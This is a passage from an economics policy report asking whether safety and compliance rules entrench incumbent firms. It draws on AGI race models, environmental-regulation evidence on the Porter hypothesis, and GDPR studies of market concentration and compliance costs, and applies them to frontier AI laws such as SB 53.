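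Equal safety demands would remove this advantage. Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the entrant's advantage as the difference in the performance the two companies would reach with unlimited data. With the same figure for language models, halving that difference multiplies the data the entrant needs by nearly 8 when the difference is large, and by about 15 when it is smaller. If the demands are equal, the two companies face the same problem, so the entrant needs as much data as the incumbent and could never catch up with one that had unlimited data.

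Exempting entrants from the safety standard gives a head start only to those that use the exemption to be less safe, not to careful entrants that hold themselves to the incumbent's standard. Jagadeesan and colleagues warn of "a race to the bottom for safety". Exempting small companies from filing reports would not have this effect, because their models could still have to meet the same standard.

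The head start also disappears if safety and performance are perfectly aligned, and it would shrink if customers paid for safety, as they do in Laufer's model. Jagadeesan and colleagues do not examine whether the entrant survives after entry. Its advantage may not last, because a company that succeeds by avoiding scrutiny will attract more of it as it grows.

### Racing to be first

The models so far either fix the number of developers or cover only whether one more can enter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how safety changes as the number grows. Its firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe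 but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises.

A much simpler version of their model shows how this can happen. Several developers with equal resources compete for one prize. A developer's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed. The chance that the winner's system is safe is the fraction of its resources it spent on safety, and if the system is unsafe, nobody gets the prize. With two developers, one that spends 1% more on speed raises its chance of winning by about 0.5%. With ten, the same increase raises its chance by about 0.9%, because its own spending is a smaller part of the total. The increase reduces its safety spending by the same amount in both cases, so developers with more rivals spend more on speed.

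If there are n developers, each ends up spending this fraction of its resources on speed:

(n − 1) / (2n − 1)

The risk of catastrophe is the same fraction. It is 33% with two developers, 40% with three and 47% with ten.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

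One firm can sometimes improve matters by credibly committing to go more slowly, because its competitors then slow down too. In a toy version with two developers, if one binds itself to spend only 30% of its resources on speed, the other cuts its own share from 33.3% to 32.5%. The committed developer's expected winnings rise from 33.3% to 33.6% of the prize, and its rival's rise to 35.1%. Because each developer gains more from its rival's restraint than from its own, both have a reason to prefer a rule that binds everyone. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that we might read some companies' calls for regulation this way.

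### Would fewer developers be safer?

If more firms make the race more dangerous, a rule that keeps entrants out might make it safer, in which case entrenchment would be a benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list consolidation among the policies that can improve welfare in some circumstances, and Dziuda suggested combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Keeping entrants out would also mean giving up some of the lower prices and new ideas they bring.

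But keeping entrants out, unlike consolidation, leaves all the existing developers in the race. SB 53 covers an estimated five to eight companies. In the toy version, adding a third developer raises the risk by nearly seven percentage points, while adding a seventh raises it from 45.5% to 46.2%. These numbers depend on the assumptions, but if most of the pressure comes from the first few rivals, blocking another one would reduce the risk only slightly.

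Two models differ on whether greater danger slows a race between AI developers, but in both a race is possible with very few competitors. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), every player loses the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. That loss therefore cancels out when a player decides how soon to deploy, and making the catastrophe worse does not slow the race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a low risk of disaster allows the firms to race forever and a high risk rules out racing forever. Firms in that model find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities.

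The finding that more firms mean more risk is also based on the assumption that the industry's total resources stay constant, but in practice new firms usually bring new money. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of firms is above the critical level. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. If so, expensive paperwork could do harm in a concentrated industry by using up money that developers would have spent partly on safety.

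The effect of a new entrant on risk also depends on how careful it is. The authors see merit in a publicly supported developer that puts safety before speed, although this adds a competitor. In the toy version, an ordinary third developer raises the risk from 33.3% to 40%, while one that always spends 90% of its resources on safety lowers it to 32.8%. High fixed costs would keep out both. An American rule would also do little to keep out foreign developers such as DeepSeek, so it might remove a careful domestic entrant and leave a less careful foreign one in the race.

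Frazier, in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, rejects the starting point and argues that competition leads to safer and cheaper products. Frazier's warning is the American car industry, where cars looked alike and innovation followed similar paths when Ford, General Motors and Chrysler dominated the market. Tsoy's model supports part of this argument, since competing travel agencies invest more in preventing accidents than would be best for the industry as a whole. But those agencies bear the losses from their own accidents, whereas in the race model a catastrophe hurts everyone and the first to arrive takes the prize. Competition seems likely to improve safety where a company loses money or customers when its product fails, and to reduce it where most of the harm falls on others and coming second is worth little. Coming second is evidently worth something today, since several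 developers sell frontier models at the same time, but the race model describes a future in which it may not be.

A safety floor could remove the need to choose between competition and safety. Suppose a rule in the toy version requires every developer to spend at least 70% of its resources on safety. All of them would prefer to spend less, so they all spend exactly 70%, and the risk is 30% whether there are two developers or ten. The floor also raises each developer's expected winnings, from 33.3% to 35% of the prize when there are two developers. A floor works only if the regulator can tell real safety work from spending that is just labelled as safety. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of safety spending.

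## Environmental rules: the statistical evidence on the Porter hypothesis

Governments have regulated air and water pollution for decades, so economists can compare thousands of regulated firms with thousands of unregulated ones, which nobody can yet do for AI laws. The comparison is difficult because strict rules often apply in places and industries that differ from the rest in other ways. Firms in trouble may also lobby successfully against a new rule, so that it binds mainly firms that were already doing well. A convincing study needs to compare similar firms that a rule treated differently because of something like a county line or a limit on plant size.

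### Research and patents

The weak version, which predicts more innovation aimed at meeting the rule, has the best support of the three. Jaffe and Palmer used data on American manufacturing between 1975 and 1991 to compare each industry with itself over time. When an industry's pollution-control spending rose by 1%, its research spending rose by about 0.15% the following year. At that rate, an industry whose pollution-control spending doubled would do about 11% more research. The industries that spent most on pollution control did the least research, but that mostly reflects what they make, since high-tech industries do a lot of research and have little pollution to clean up.

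Jaffe and Palmer found no significant effect on patents. Perhaps the extra research produced little, but the patent data were also crude. The US patent office sorted inventions by technology rather than industry, so a fuel-injection controller from General Motors would probably have counted as electronics. The figures for compliance spending are also flawed, because they measure how firms respond to a rule, not how strict it is. An industry that complies clumsily spends more, while one where a severe rule closes many plants may spend less. Jaffe and Palmer could not tell whether the extra research was an expensive way of coping with the rules or a sign that firms had begun to think more creatively.

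Studies that count only environmental patents usually find an increase, and Ambec and colleagues list seven of them. One, by David Popp, found that patents for the relevant control technology rose steeply in the United States, Germany and Japan when each country introduced strict limits on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides.

Europe's carbon market allowed a better test. Since 2005, more than 12,000 power stations and factories have had to hold a tradable permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To save on administration, the system covers only large plants, so a company with one big boiler can be regulated while a company of the same size with several small boilers is not. *Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) used this difference to compare regulated firms with unregulated ones that had similar resources and previous patenting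 rates.

Among the 3,428 regulated firms that Calel and Dechezleprêtre could match in this way, the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2%. Across all of the roughly 5,500 regulated firms, the increase was 9.1%. Patenting for other technologies did not fall, so firms had not just moved researchers away from those technologies. But regulated firms hold a small share of all patents, and the increase added less than 1% to low-carbon patenting in Europe. They also looked at 12,000 firms that probably supplied or bought the technology, and found no convincing evidence that those firms had responded. Permits cost only about €10 on average in the first five years, so a stricter system might have had a larger effect.

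The research stayed almost entirely within the firms that the rule covered. Frontier AI laws also have coverage thresholds, and they might increase safety research at a few large developers and hardly anywhere else. This concentration would matter less for AI if those developers already do much of the relevant research, which seems likely because few others can train a frontier model to study.

### Outcomes, methods and prices

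The narrow version favours rules that set outcomes over rules that prescribe methods. Its standard example is sulphur dioxide from American power plants. The old rules required scrubbers, machines that clean the gas before it leaves the chimney, to remove 90% of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal and 70% from low-sulphur coal. Nobody had a reason to build a scrubber that removed 95%. In 1990, Congress replaced this system with tradable allowances, so a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the allowances it no longer needed.

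Burtraw, in a study summarised by Ambec and colleagues, found that allowance trading made compliance considerably cheaper, although compliance still cost the industry money overall. Plants switched to coal with less sulphur or learned to blend fuels. Within companies, responsibility moved from engineers and chemists to financial executives, who treated allowances as assets to manage.

However, flexible rules can save firms money by letting them comply without inventing anything. Calel and Dechezleprêtre cite research showing that patents for controlling sulphur dioxide fell steeply after trading began in 1995, apart from an early rise in patents for more efficient scrubbers. The rules let plants switch to low-sulphur coal, which was a cheaper way to comply.

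A tax may give firms a more lasting incentive to cut pollution than a standard does. Driesen, whom Ambec and colleagues quote, argues that firms stop cutting once they meet a standard, whereas a firm that pays a tax saves money with every further cut. Sweden introduced a charge on nitrogen oxides in 1992, and a study of 114 combustion plants found that by 1996 they had greatly reduced their emissions at little or no cost.

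Broader comparisons disagree with one another. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries. Companies were more likely to invest in environmental research if they faced performance standards, which set a result and leave the method open. Neither taxes nor standards that named a technology had a significant effect. Benatti, Groiss and colleagues at the European Central Bank (2024), in *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation*, followed companies' patents for five years after their governments tightened environmental policy. Clean patents increased after governments raised subsidies or tightened rules such as emission limits, but did not increase significantly after they tightened taxes and permit schemes.

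Part of the confusion is about which rules count as flexible. Economists often test the narrow version by comparing taxes and permits with all other rules. But an emission limit also sets an outcome, so a study in which limits do better than taxes is not evidence against the narrow version as Jaffe and Palmer defined it. The survey by Lanoie and colleagues makes the more relevant comparison, between rules that set an outcome and rules that require a particular technology, and its results favour setting an outcome. None of this research shows convincingly that pricing pollution produces more innovation than limiting it.

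### Whether the innovation pays

The strong version of the hypothesis is about profits, but most studies that test it measure productivity, usually total factor productivity, which is the amount a firm produces from a given quantity of labour, machinery and materials. A factory that hires a compliance officer has one more worker and no more output, so its productivity falls. Such a fall means that the rule cost the firm more than the firm gained from it, but the rule may still be worthwhile, because cleaner air does not count as output.

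Lanoie and colleagues tested Porter's full argument that regulation leads to innovation, which in turn improves business results. Companies that thought their rules were stricter did more environmental innovation, and that innovation improved their results. But complying with the rules also hurt results directly, and the gains from innovation made up for only part of that loss.

The most detailed American evidence is in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012). Under the Clean Air Act, the federal government decides each year whether a county's air meets the national standard for each of several pollutants. If a county fails the standard for a pollutant, plants there that emit a lot of it face stricter rules. Greenstone and colleagues could therefore compare these plants with similar plants in cleaner counties,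 with low-emission plants in the same county, and with themselves in years when the county's status was different. A county's status also depended partly on luck. In the 1970s, for example, the wind often carried air that already exceeded the ozone standard into the New York region.

Greenstone and colleagues used nearly 1.2 million observations of plants between 1972 and 1993. Among heavy polluters that stayed open, the stricter rules lowered productivity by about 2.6%. They thought this figure too low, partly because regulated plants may charge more, so their revenue overstates their output. The worst-affected plants had also probably closed, and so were missing from the comparison. Correcting for both problems raised the estimated loss to 4.8%, or about $21 billion a year in 2010 prices, equal to 8.8% of manufacturing profits.

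The effect varied widely between industries. Makers of organic chemicals lost about 17% of their productivity, while pulp and paper plants gained 2.5%. Oil refineries seemed to become more productive under the carbon monoxide rules, which Greenstone and colleagues accept as some evidence for the Porter hypothesis. Most of the rules required plants to install specific equipment, and Porter never expected much from such rules. The study is therefore strong evidence that ordinary regulation is costly, but weaker evidence about the well-designed regulation he had in mind.

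Porter's defenders also say innovation takes time. In earlier work on 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, described by Ambec and colleagues, Lanoie and others found that stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year but raised it by a larger amount in the third and fourth. Greenstone and colleagues found no such recovery. When they added the effects of the two previous years, the estimated loss grew from 1.7% to 3.1%. The Quebec study tracked whole sectors and the American one tracked individual plants, which may explain some of the disagreement.

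Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most common result was statistically insignificant, meaning the estimate was too close to zero, given its margin of error, to distinguish a gain from a loss. Positive results were more likely for states, regions and countries than for plants, firms and industries. They regard this as consistent with the strong version of the hypothesis, since innovation by one firm may help others nearby. But a country's average can also rise because its weakest firms have closed.

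### How an average can rise while every firm loses

Suppose an industry has four firms with 100 workers each. Their output per worker is 60, 90, 110 and 140, so the industry average is 100. A new rule reduces output per worker by 3% at every firm, which forces the weakest firm to close. The other three now produce 87.3, 106.7 and 135.8 per worker, so the industry average rises to about 110.

The industry's productivity has risen by 10%, although the rule made no firm more productive. An economist with only industry-level data might report a Porter effect, but tracking the three surviving firms would show that each became 3% less productive.

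The rise in average productivity may or may not be good for the economy. If the three surviving firms hire the closed firm's 100 workers and are just as productive with them, total output rises from 40,000 to about 44,000. If nobody hires those workers, output falls to about 33,000. Average productivity is the same in both cases, so researchers also have to track workers and sales to tell them apart.

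This seems to have happened in practice. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a 2017 study by Albrizio, Koźluk and Zipperer, who looked at industries in 17 rich countries and at individual firms in 11 of them. When governments tightened environmental policy, productivity grew faster in the most technologically advanced industries and did not slow in any industry. Among individual firms, however, only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost.

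Albrizio and colleagues attribute the difference between the firm and industry results to firms closing. The firm figures mostly cover survivors, while the industry figures also reflect closures and new firms. The researchers had no direct record of closures, so they estimated survival from firms' ages and found that less productive firms were less likely to survive. This finding makes their explanation plausible, but it does not prove that the rules caused the closures, because unproductive firms tend to close with or without a new rule.

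### Large polluters in the euro area

A second study by the European Central Bank team, *Environmental regulation and productivity growth in the euro area*, examines which firms cope best when policy tightens. It covers almost three million firms in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium between 2003 and 2019. It measures policy with an OECD index that rises when a government increases taxes on pollution, lowers emission limits or spends more on green subsidies.

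Few of these firms publish their emissions, so Benatti and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on about 35,000 firms with known emissions and used it to estimate the other firms' emissions from their accounts. They then compared heavy polluters with light ones for up to five years after each tightening of policy. A national policy should affect heavy polluters more, so a gap that opens between the two groups afterwards is probably due to the policy.

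A large tightening of environmental policy reduced heavy polluters' productivity growth by about four percentage points over five years, roughly a third of what they would normally have achieved. Light polluters suffered no loss. Emission limits did the most damage, while taxes and permits did less. Subsidies for green technology hurt heavy polluters at first but later raised their productivity. Benatti and colleagues rejected the strong version of the Porter hypothesis for firms in general.

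Benatti and colleagues reported one exception, the largest heavy polluters, which became more productive within three years. This is the finding most relevant to entrenchment, and they attribute it to easier access to finance and more experience with innovation. To see what helps a firm cope, they compared heavy polluters that differed in one characteristic at a time. The table shows how much of the average heavy polluter's loss each difference offset after three years.

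| Characteristic | Difference between firms | Share of the loss offset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 3,300 more | About a tenth |
| Patented inventions | 37 more | About a tenth |
| Share of funding from owners, not lenders | 31% higher | About a fifth |
| Productivity before the tightening | One standard deviation higher | More than all of it |
| Age of the firm | One standard deviation older | No detectable effect |

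All five comparisons use a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely firms differ. On that basis, being large helps very little, and being productive to begin with matters far more. If each additional 3,300 employees offset the same amount of the loss, a firm would need about 37,000 more employees for size alone to cancel it.

Firm size mattered more in another comparison in the same study. When governments tightened emission limits, small heavy polluters lost productivity, while large ones did about as well as light polluters. Size made little difference for taxes and permits. Emission limits may therefore favour large firms more than taxes and permits do. But the two comparisons are hard to reconcile, so the safest reading is that size helps by an uncertain amount.

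Older firms had no detectable advantage over younger ones, so the study does not support the entrenchment claim that simply being established makes a rule easier to bear. Money and experience with innovation did help, but a new firm can have both if investors back it.

Benatti and colleagues used the number of employees as one of the main inputs to their emissions estimates, so the firms they class as heavy polluters tend to be large already. They also could not fully track which firms entered or closed, so they measured how well existing firms coped, which is not enough to show whether regulation kept new ones out.

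### Exit and upgrading in China

*Greening to grow* (Lu and Pless, 2026) does look at firm exit. In 1998, China designated about half of its prefectures, a level of local government, for tighter control of sulphur dioxide. Firms there had to adopt pollution controls or cleaner technology. Lu and Pless compared changes in industrial firms' productivity between regulated and unregulated prefectures, separating heavily polluting industries from less polluting ones. The data run from 1996 to 2006, according to their VoxChina summary (2025). About 95% of the firms had only one plant, so few could avoid the rules by shifting production elsewhere.

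Relative to unregulated firms, productivity at regulated firms rose by about 5% in the less polluting industries and stayed about the same in the more polluting ones. Strict regulation therefore did no visible harm to average productivity, even where compliance cost the most.

Lu and Pless attribute these results to three changes: some unproductive firms closed; workers, capital and sales moved to better firms; and surviving firms replaced old machinery and used their materials more efficiently. Only the last is the effect Porter described. Firms upgraded in both cleaner and dirtier industries, but expanded only in the cleaner ones.

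Ownership made a large difference. Private firms tended either to upgrade or to close, while state-owned enterprises did not see comparable productivity gains. Lu and Pless suggest that the government may have protected the state-owned enterprises. If so, the firms with the most political support had the least need to respond, and an economist could not have seen this from the text of the rule alone.

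Other evidence from China is much less favourable to the hypothesis. He, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Environmental Regulation and Firm Productivity in China*, studied water pollution. China's monitoring stations measure pollution from upstream, and local officials' careers depend partly on the readings, so officials have a reason to be strict with factories just upstream of a station and little reason to be strict with those just downstream. Productivity in polluting industries was 27% lower upstream of the stations than downstream. *Environmental Regulation and Firm-Level Productivity* (2018), a presentation of the same research, adds that emissions were 48% lower upstream and that non-polluting industries had no such productivity gap.

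He and colleagues compared neighbouring factories, and those a short way downriver escaped the strict enforcement. Lu and Pless studied a policy that covered whole prefectures, so a firm's local competitors had to comply too. This may partly explain the different results, and it would fit the argument that firms can better afford a rule that also binds their rivals. But the two studies also cover different pollutants and methods of enforcement, and the 27% loss applies only to polluting industries, where Lu and Pless found no gain either.

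Higher productivity can also come with less competition. Li and Wang, in *Environmental Regulation and Firms' Extensive Margin Decisions*, used registration records for every firm in 35 Chinese industries between 1991 and 2010. They found that environmental rules discouraged new firms from entering and made existing ones more likely to close, which slowed the growth in the number of firms. That alone does not prove entrenchment, because an industry can lose many inefficient firms and remain highly competitive. Neither productivity nor the number of firms measures how hard the survivors had to compete afterwards.

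### From pollution to AI

The best American estimate is that environmental rules caused a loss at polluting plants, and studies elsewhere most often find no clear effect. If such rules don't usually pay for themselves, even where compliance can save materials and energy, we have little reason to expect a frontier AI safety law to do so. The exceptions, such as the gains at Chinese firms, came partly from replacing outdated machinery. Frontier developers already compete to use the newest chips and methods, so they probably have fewer such gains left to make. Some safety work, such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably, may still pay for itself, but testing for rare and severe harms probably won't.

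The weak version applies better to AI, because it doesn't require the research to be profitable. The narrow version is harder to apply. Lanoie and colleagues' results suggest that regulators should set the required outcome and let firms choose how to achieve it. A regulator can measure the sulphur dioxide coming out of a chimney, but nobody has an equally good measure of a model's chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If nobody can measure compliance with a limit, it gives developers more freedom without much pressure to innovate.

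Losing firms would also affect frontier AI differently from Chinese manufacturing, where thousands could close and still leave plenty of competitors. SB 53 covers so few companies that losing one or two would change the market. Average productivity might still rise if the weakest developer left, but customers would have fewer suppliers. The finding that regulation moves business towards more productive firms is therefore less reassuring for frontier AI than for steel or textiles.

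These productivity studies mostly leave open whether rules favour careful firms. Benatti and colleagues sorted firms by their estimated emissions, which depend heavily on size and industry, and Lu and Pless sorted them by industry. A bakery emits less than a cement works even if its owner is no more careful. Neither study compared similar firms within one industry by how much each had done to cut pollution before the rule.

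Research on the US Toxics Release Inventory comes somewhat closer to showing whether regulation rewards careful companies. Ambec and colleagues report that companies on average lost market value on the day the government first published their toxic emissions figures. The companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions most, and later cuts raised the value of companies' intangible assets. Investors evidently cared about the information, but much of the reward may have gone to heavy polluters that reformed rather than to companies that had always been clean. If AI disclosure worked the same way, it could give careless developers a good reason to improve without giving careful ones much of an advantage.

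## Compliance costs and firm size: privacy law and other natural experiments

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a better test of the entrenchment claim than pollution rules are, because the claim is mostly about paperwork, lawyers and legal risk, while pollution rules often require new equipment. The GDPR gives people rights over data about them, such as the right to see or erase it, and requires organisations to secure the data, keep records of how they use it and report breaches. It took effect on 25 May 2018, two years after it was enacted. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. The regulation applies to restaurants as well as Google, and *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of firms affected at more than 20 million.

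Economists treat the GDPR as a natural experiment, an event that changed conditions for some firms and not others without any researcher arranging it. They have used it to study market shares, the entry of new products, start-up funding and how compliance costs vary with firm size.

### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host video, and these vendors usually receive data about each visitor. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly scanned 27,303 popular websites between May and December 2018, posing as a visitor from France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before the GDPR took effect and 12.4 a week afterwards.

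Websites mostly dropped small vendors. To measure the effect on concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each vendor's percentage share of all the links between websites and vendors, then added the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index and a market of 100 equal vendors scores 100. The score rose 17%, from 146 to 171. The index counts Google's services as separate vendors, so it understates how much of the market Google held. Google's combined share of the links rose from 28.8% to 31.9%.

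A fixed compliance cost per vendor could explain why the largest vendors did better even though every vendor faced the same legal text. Suppose a website uses five vendors. The largest earns the site €500 a month, and the others earn it €80, €60, €40 and €20. A new law costs the site an extra €50 a month per vendor in paperwork and legal risk, which is a tenth of what the largest vendor earns it but more than either of the smallest two does. The site therefore drops those two and keeps the other three. If every website used the same large vendor and made the same calculation, that vendor's share of all links would rise from a fifth to a third, even though it gained no customers.

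The actual pattern was similar. Google and Facebook both lost websites, but smaller vendors lost proportionally more. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The websites' own choices seem to explain most of the rise in concentration, which was about as large on sites without a known consent tool as on sites with one. Some economists had expected concentration to rise because people would more readily consent to sharing data with companies they recognised.

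The law helped incumbents Google and Facebook relative to their competitors, and there is little sign that it did so because they were more careful with data. Johnson and colleagues mention that websites may have chosen the vendors that were best at complying. But in 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's standard system for passing on users' consent, so working with them took extra effort, and websites kept them anyway.

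Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, as the table shows.

| Change since just before the GDPR | After one week | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | −15% | 0% |
| Advertising vendors per website | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration, all vendors | +17% | +1% |
| Concentration, advertising vendors | +25% | +6% |

*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of earlier research, cites the 17% increase as evidence that small and medium-sized firms are increasingly disadvantaged. The increase is weak support for that claim because it had almost disappeared within seven months. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the law. Websites had been adding vendors at about 6% a year, so a return to the old level may still leave them with fewer vendors than they would otherwise have had. Johnson and colleagues had no clean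 comparison group, because the GDPR also covers American sites that target European visitors, and they trust the one-week figures more than the later ones.

Weak enforcement may be another reason the effect faded. National regulators enforce the GDPR, and in a 2020 survey 21 of 30 said they lacked the staff, money or technology to do it properly. No regulator fined this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. Sites whose visitors came mainly from countries with stricter regulators added back somewhat fewer vendors during 2018, although they had also cut fewer at the start.

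Later events suggest that the effect returns when websites expect enforcement. The advertising industry introduced a stricter consent system in autumn 2020, and a French compliance deadline passed in spring 2021. Each time, Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut vendors and concentration rose.

Mobile apps did not follow the same pattern. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared apps in the UK version of Google's Play Store and found no large change in how many outside companies tracked their users. Google and Facebook dominated app tracking both before and after the law.

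The GDPR also created business for new vendors. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked the companies that supply the pop-ups asking for consent to cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a visitor. Before the GDPR, more than 40% of sampled sites with a consent tool used Iubenda, an early supplier with mostly Italian customers. Newer competitors such as OneTrust and Cookiebot quickly eroded its lead. So a rule can favour large firms in one market while opening another to entrants.

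### New apps and young companies

Entrenchment depends on whether new competitors keep arriving, which existing vendors' market shares don't show. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in the Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They also estimated a model of app use and developers' decisions about when to release new apps. It predicts that the GDPR reduces both app use and consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, by about a third in the long run.

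These effects are very large, but researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out in a response that the study has no control group of similar apps that the GDPR did not affect. This makes it difficult to separate the law's effect from other changes in the Play Store at the time. The researchers thought other factors might explain the departures better, and that the study probably overestimated the departures. The same weakness affects the estimated fall in new apps and the long-run predictions. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the estimate of a third is probably too high.

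*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU with investment in the United States and elsewhere. After the GDPR took effect, EU companies had 26.1% fewer deals a month and raised 33.8% less per deal. These figures were released by DCI, a research institute whose parent organisation, Data Catalyst, supported Wagman's work. The published version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, found much weaker effects between the law's enactment in 2016 and its start in 2018. The effects were strongest for newer companies, those that depend on data and those that sell to consumers.

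This comes closer to supporting the entrenchment claim, because investors seem to have pulled back most from the youngest companies. But the losses are relative. MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* reports that the number of EU deals was roughly flat from 2017 to 2018, while deals in the United States and elsewhere grew by half. That left EU deals about a third below where the same growth would have put them. The result therefore depends on the assumption that European investment would have grown as fast as American investment without the GDPR. An American boom unrelated to privacy would make the law's effect look worse than it was. The study also covers only about a year after the law took effect.

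A follow-up study suggests that the law affected who invested as well as how much. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that established American investors were less likely after the GDPR to lead a group of investors in an EU company or to invest in one alone. Lead investors in completed deals also tended to be closer to the company. A lead investor usually evaluates the company and organises the funding, so a start-up without one may struggle to attract other investors.

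### What compliance costs by firm size

None of these studies measures what compliance cost a small firm compared with a large one. Demirer and colleagues, who revised their paper in February 2026, come closest. They used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU and American firms in the same industries with similar earlier usage. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than the American firms.

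To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how firms normally adjust their mix of data and computing when prices change, then calculated what increase in the price of data would have produced the shift they observed. On average, the GDPR had the same effect as a 22% increase. The equivalent increase was 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and fell steadily with size to 14% for the largest fifth.

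The law therefore raised the cost of data about twice as much for the smallest firms as for the largest. In the earlier example of two firms and one rule, a firm gained if its rival's cost rose by more than twice its own, so the difference is big enough to matter in principle. But data is a small part of what most firms spend, and Demirer and colleagues estimated that total production costs rose by only 0.1% in manufacturing and 0.6% in software. If data made up the same share of costs at software firms of every size, the smallest would have paid roughly 0.6% more and the largest 0.3%. That difference would hurt a firm with thin margins, but would rarely keep a promising one out of the market.

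That estimate leaves out fixed compliance costs, such as employing a data protection officer, which should weigh most on small firms. It also excludes multinationals, including the technology companies that people usually suspect of benefiting, so the true gap between small and large firms could be considerably wider.

The GDPR studies also put no value on privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* notes that apps became less intrusive. Presumably, the law meant firms to give up some of the data they stopped storing. Goldberg, one of the researchers behind the study of websites, explains that when a site records fewer visits, either fewer people came or the site stopped recording some of them. A drop in visitors is an economic loss, while a drop in recording is a gain in privacy.

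These studies also do not show whether the law favoured careful firms. Demirer and colleagues compared firms by size, and Jia and colleagues separated newer companies from older ones, but neither sorted firms by how well they had protected data before 2018.

### Why medium-sized firms can pay the most

The GDPR covers small firms as well as large ones, but many rules exempt small firms or treat them more lightly. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) measured the combined burden of all regulation on American firms between 2002 and 2014 in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, then used wage records from about 1.2 million workplaces to calculate how much employers paid for this work. Under their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance.

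The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size until a firm has about 500 employees, then falls. At around that size, the share is 47% larger than for the smallest firms and 18% larger than for the largest. These figures imply that the share is about 25% larger for the largest firms than for the smallest. That contradicts the simple version of the entrenchment claim, in which the burden falls steadily as firms grow.

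Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes. Small firms are exempt from some rules, so the burden grows as firms grow and more rules apply to them. Large firms then save money by giving the work to specialists, whose cost they can spread over many employees. Trebbi and colleagues found no evidence that differences in how inspectors treat firms of different sizes had a substantial effect.

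The firms with the heaviest burden are often best placed to challenge an incumbent, since a company with 500 employees has already survived its early years. A rule can therefore spare start-ups and still protect the largest companies from their most serious competitors. The study may also understate the burden on new firms, because it does not separately measure the one-off cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system, which existing firms paid long ago.

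### What an exemption costs

An exemption can also discourage firms from growing. Until 2018, French companies faced many extra duties once they had 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents to measure innovation at 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with a patent dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

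Firms with 45 to 49 employees might have differed from others in some way unrelated to the law, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how manufacturers responded when their foreign markets grew for reasons outside their control. For example, China might begin buying more of a product that a French firm already exported there. A 10% larger market increased patenting by about 1.1% on average. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less than the trend for other sizes would predict.

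Aghion and colleagues estimate that the duties had the same effect as a 2.6% tax on the profits of firms above the threshold. A firm with 49 employees and an annual profit of €500,000 might consider a small product improvement that would add €10,000 in profit but require two more employees. With 51 employees, the duties would cost it 2.6% of €510,000, or €13,260, so the improvement would leave it worse off. A major invention that doubled its workforce and profit would bring in another €500,000 and cost it €26,000 in duties, so the threshold would hardly affect the decision to pursue it.

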